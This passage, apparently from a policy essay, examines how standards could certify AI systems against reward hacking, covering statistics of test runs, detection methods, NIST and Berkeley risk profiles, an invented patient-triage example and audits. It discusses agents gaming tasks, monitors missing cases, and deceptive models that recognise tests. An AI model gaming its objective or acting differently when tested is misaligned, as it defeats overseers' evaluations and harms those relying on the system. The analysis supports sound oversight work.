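Even the 1% limit depends on conditions that a real test may not meet, such as the assessor noticing every case. If the monitor catches only half of them, as some monitors did on software repairs, the limit doubles to 2%.

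The runs also have to be independent. An assessor who runs ten tasks 30 times each has 300 runs, but if the agent always games certain tasks and never games others, the repeats add no information. If the agent games none of the ten tasks, the assessor can conclude only that it would game at most about 26% of tasks.

Developers can also keep submitting versions of an agent until one passes. An agent that games 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without gaming any. If its developer submits ten slightly different versions with the same fault, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A standard with a pass mark would therefore have to require developers to report every attempt.

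The most important condition is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 5% of customers' requests are impossible to fulfil honestly, the agent games 60% of those, and the test contains none. The agent would then game 3% of all requests, three times the supposed limit of 1%, and repeating the same test wouldn't reveal it.

Other industries set numerical limits on very rare events. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, note that designers of US nuclear reactors must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate this figure from what they know about how the parts work and fail, not by running a reactor for 30,000 years. AI developers know much less about how their systems work and fail. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that regulators might accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of AI systems escaping human control. Even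 300,000 test runs in which a system never gamed its task couldn't establish that figure, because gaming a task is a different event from escaping control, and someone would still have to argue how often the first leads to the second.

### Which methods could support a pass mark

Some methods come closer to a conformity test than others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) addresses repeatability by building shortcuts into a task so that software can detect with certainty whether a model used one. No judge has to interpret the model's behaviour, but the test covers only the shortcuts the researchers built in.

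| Method | Defined construct | Repeatable results | Threshold | Access an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the objective would reward; hazard analysis | Yes, once the purpose is in writing | Partly; reviewers notice different things | None | The objective and the stated purpose |
| Scoring edited examples with the reward code | Yes, for each listed kind of cheating | Yes | Possible: the dishonest version must score lower | Reward code and logs of past runs |
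| Distances between reward functions | Only if an intended reward exists to compare with | Good in tiny environments, poor in large ones | None that carries over between systems | Reward code and the training environment |
| Comparing the reward's rankings with people's | Yes | Depends on who ranks and which runs they see | Possible, but easy to pass with a poor choice of runs | Reward scores for chosen runs |
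| Behavioural tests for gaming | Only for the shortcuts in the test | Good when software detects the shortcut | Possible for a narrow claim | Ordinary use of the model |
| Scoring against a behaviour specification | As clear as the document's wording | Moderate; judges disagree | Possible if the standard fixes the judges and voting rule | Ordinary use and a published specification |
| Changing what a model believes about its grader | Yes: how far behaviour depends on the grader | Varies from test to test | None yet | Permission to train the model further |
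| Reading internal activity | Not settled | Not yet reliable enough | None | The model's weights or the developer's help |

No method in the table could support a certificate that an objective matches designer intent. Edited examples and behavioural tests with automatic detection are best suited to a narrower pass mark because an assessor can repeat both. A standard could also require that the dishonest version score lower, which avoids having to agree on an acceptable number.

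Even these tests would become outdated if a committee fixed the list of shortcuts and reviewed it every five years. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which each repair to a reward tends to lead to new gaming in some unmonitored respect. Publishing the list would also let developers see exactly which behaviour to train away. A committee could reduce both problems by standardising how to build, check and report a test, and letting assessors supply new tasks.

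### Requiring a process instead

A standard can also require developers to document risks that nobody can measure. Subcategory Measure 1.1 of NIST's framework already calls for organisations to document the risks that they can't or won't measure. Such a requirement would meet the 2022 criterion from Barrett and colleagues that guidance be measurable or at least documentable.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), written by UC Berkeley researchers, is the fullest example. It follows the structure of NIST's framework and adds guidance for developers of the largest models. Under Map 5.1, which covers possible impacts, the researchers list large harms from mis-specified objectives or wrongly learned goals, such as harms from using a short-term metric in place of a long-term outcome. In a footnote, they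 recommend two questions from Rudner and Toner, published by CSET in 2021, including what "perverse behavior" the objective could reward. These questions are therefore part of a usable profile, although NIST didn't write it.

Barrett and colleagues also tell developers not to ignore a risk because it is hard to measure, and they name mis-specified objectives among the risks to track even when nobody can measure them yet. Tracking such risks is one of the profile's high-priority steps, which together form its minimum expectations. Developers can use a risk register and qualitative methods, and should revisit the entry later. The profile also repeats an action from NIST's generative AI profile, which is to model the errors in each metric and show that the metric has construct validity.

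The profile has two gaps. It is mainly for developers of very large models, so it would not reach the maker of a hiring tool. It also puts mis-specified objectives and wrongly learned goals in one entry, although they need different remedies. A drafter could fix both by taking the questions out of the footnote and writing a requirement for any system whose failure could seriously affect people:

> Before training, the developer shall record the system's purpose, its objective, and the ways the developer has found for a system to meet the objective without serving the purpose.

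*Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from Berkeley's research centre CITRIS, called the 2025 version the profile's first annual update, but a 2026 edition does not seem to have followed. Instead, a Berkeley team published a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the agent profile names reward hacking as a risk and sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, with stricter oversight for the top two. It recommends checking an agent's plans before it acts on them, and treating agents as untrusted where people can't follow their reasoning well enough.

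According to PPC Land, the agent profile describes many measurement techniques as underdeveloped, particularly those for deceptive alignment and long-term harms. *Governance by Design* (2026) criticises the profile for describing alignment as a "nascent field with subjective values", which leaves it with little guidance on which values an agent should follow. This gap matters less in a check for mis-specification than in a guide to ethics, because the check needs only a written purpose to compare with the objective.

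### An entry for one system

The example entry below is for an invented company that sells software for choosing patients who need extra care. No standards body has adopted the entry, and its numbers are made up. The subcategories are NIST's.

| Subcategory | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Map 1.1: purpose | Find the patients whose health would improve most with regular visits from a nurse. The training objective is to predict each patient's care costs next year. |
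| Map 5.1: possible impacts | The system could predict costs well and pass over sick people who rarely see a doctor. It could also favour people who choose expensive treatment. |
| Measure 1.1: choice of metric | Compare patients with equal scores by their number of chronic conditions. The team rejected days in hospital, which also depend on access to care. |
| Measure 2.5: validity | At the score needed to join the programme, patients living near a clinic and patients living far from one must differ by no more than 0.5 conditions on average. Test 1,000 patients from each group. |
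| Measure 3.2: what remains hard to measure | Undiagnosed illness. Each quarter, outside doctors examine 50 patients with low scores. |
| Manage 1.1: decision to proceed | Do not release the system if it fails the comparison. Change the objective, test again, and keep the results of every attempt. |
| Manage 2.4: stopping | The head of nursing can return to doctors' referrals on the same day. |
| Govern 2.1: responsibility | The medical director signs the purpose and the head of engineering signs the objective. Either change needs both signatures. |
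| Govern 4.2: communication | Hospitals receive this entry before they buy. Assessors can also see the training objective and data. |

Suppose the comparison finds an average of 5.1 chronic conditions among patients who live far from a clinic and 3.9 among those who live near one. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.18. The gap of 1.2 far exceeds both that margin and the threshold, so the company can't release the system. The company might then train the system to predict how a patient's health will change, and repeat the comparison.

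The number of conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so the comparison probably understates the problem. The entry therefore includes examinations by outside doctors, though 50 examinations that find nobody wrongly passed over would only show that the rate is below about 6%. The threshold of 0.5 is also a judgement, but a hospital or regulator can see it and object before any patient loses a place.

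### When the process becomes paperwork

Someone who had never looked at the system could fill in that table in an afternoon. A company could also reword the purpose to match the objective, as it could under the EU AI Act. These loopholes are the best argument against process requirements. They become more serious if the requirements become law, because companies that face a fine for a missing document will certainly produce one. The Berkeley team's *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, in Tech Policy Press, argues for making such standards mandatory and giving regulators the power to enforce them.

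An auditor who only compares one document with another won't catch this. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a similar problem in reviews of software written by AI agents, and argues that more automated reviewing doesn't solve it on its own. Barrett and colleagues quote a warning that shallow audits can give "a sense of false assurance", and recommend that assessors have enough time, information and access for the level of risk.

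Auditors can make it harder to pass with empty paperwork. They can check that the record dates from before training, look for metrics that the team considered and rejected, and ask what the team changed as a result. They can also answer the question about perverse behaviour themselves and compare their list with the developer's. If the developer found eight ways to exploit the objective, the auditor found ten, and four appear on both lists, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. The two lists contain 14 distinct exploits, so about six are probably still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because both parties will have found the obvious ones. A developer whose list contained only one of the auditor's ten would need to explain why it missed the others.

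A safety case requires more than a correctly completed form, because the assessor can reject the developer's argument that the system is safe. Wasil and colleagues want safety cases for high-risk AI, with regulators setting the acceptable level of risk and developers bearing the burden of proof. For the patient software, the argument might begin with the claim that patients with equal scores have equal needs. The comparison of chronic conditions would be evidence for that claim, and the company would have to answer the objection that people who rarely see a doctor lack diagnoses.

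Wasil and colleagues sort the technical evidence by whether it concerns a system's behaviour, internal workings or development. One of their behavioural examples suits mis-specified feedback particularly well. A novice gives feedback while a system learns a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. For example, a medical chatbot that had learned only to sound convincing to patients would fail when a doctor checked its answers.

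To test tools that examine models' internal workings, Wasil and colleagues propose giving a developer, say, 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and asking it to identify the deceptive ones using only cases where all the models behave identically. This would measure the tools' success rate, which would have to be known before a standard could rely on them. Wasil and colleagues accept that in 2024 no such research could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They also expect behavioural evidence to be least reliable for the most powerful systems, which are the most likely to recognise a test.

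Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, and a developer could easily use 300 clean runs to argue that a system is safe because nobody found a problem. Guarding against this requires an assessor who understands the system well enough to reject a weak case, and whom the developer can't replace with a more agreeable one. Such people are scarce and a full safety case is expensive, so it makes sense to require one only where a failure could do severe harm. For most other systems, the written comparison and an auditor's independent list would take a few days' work.
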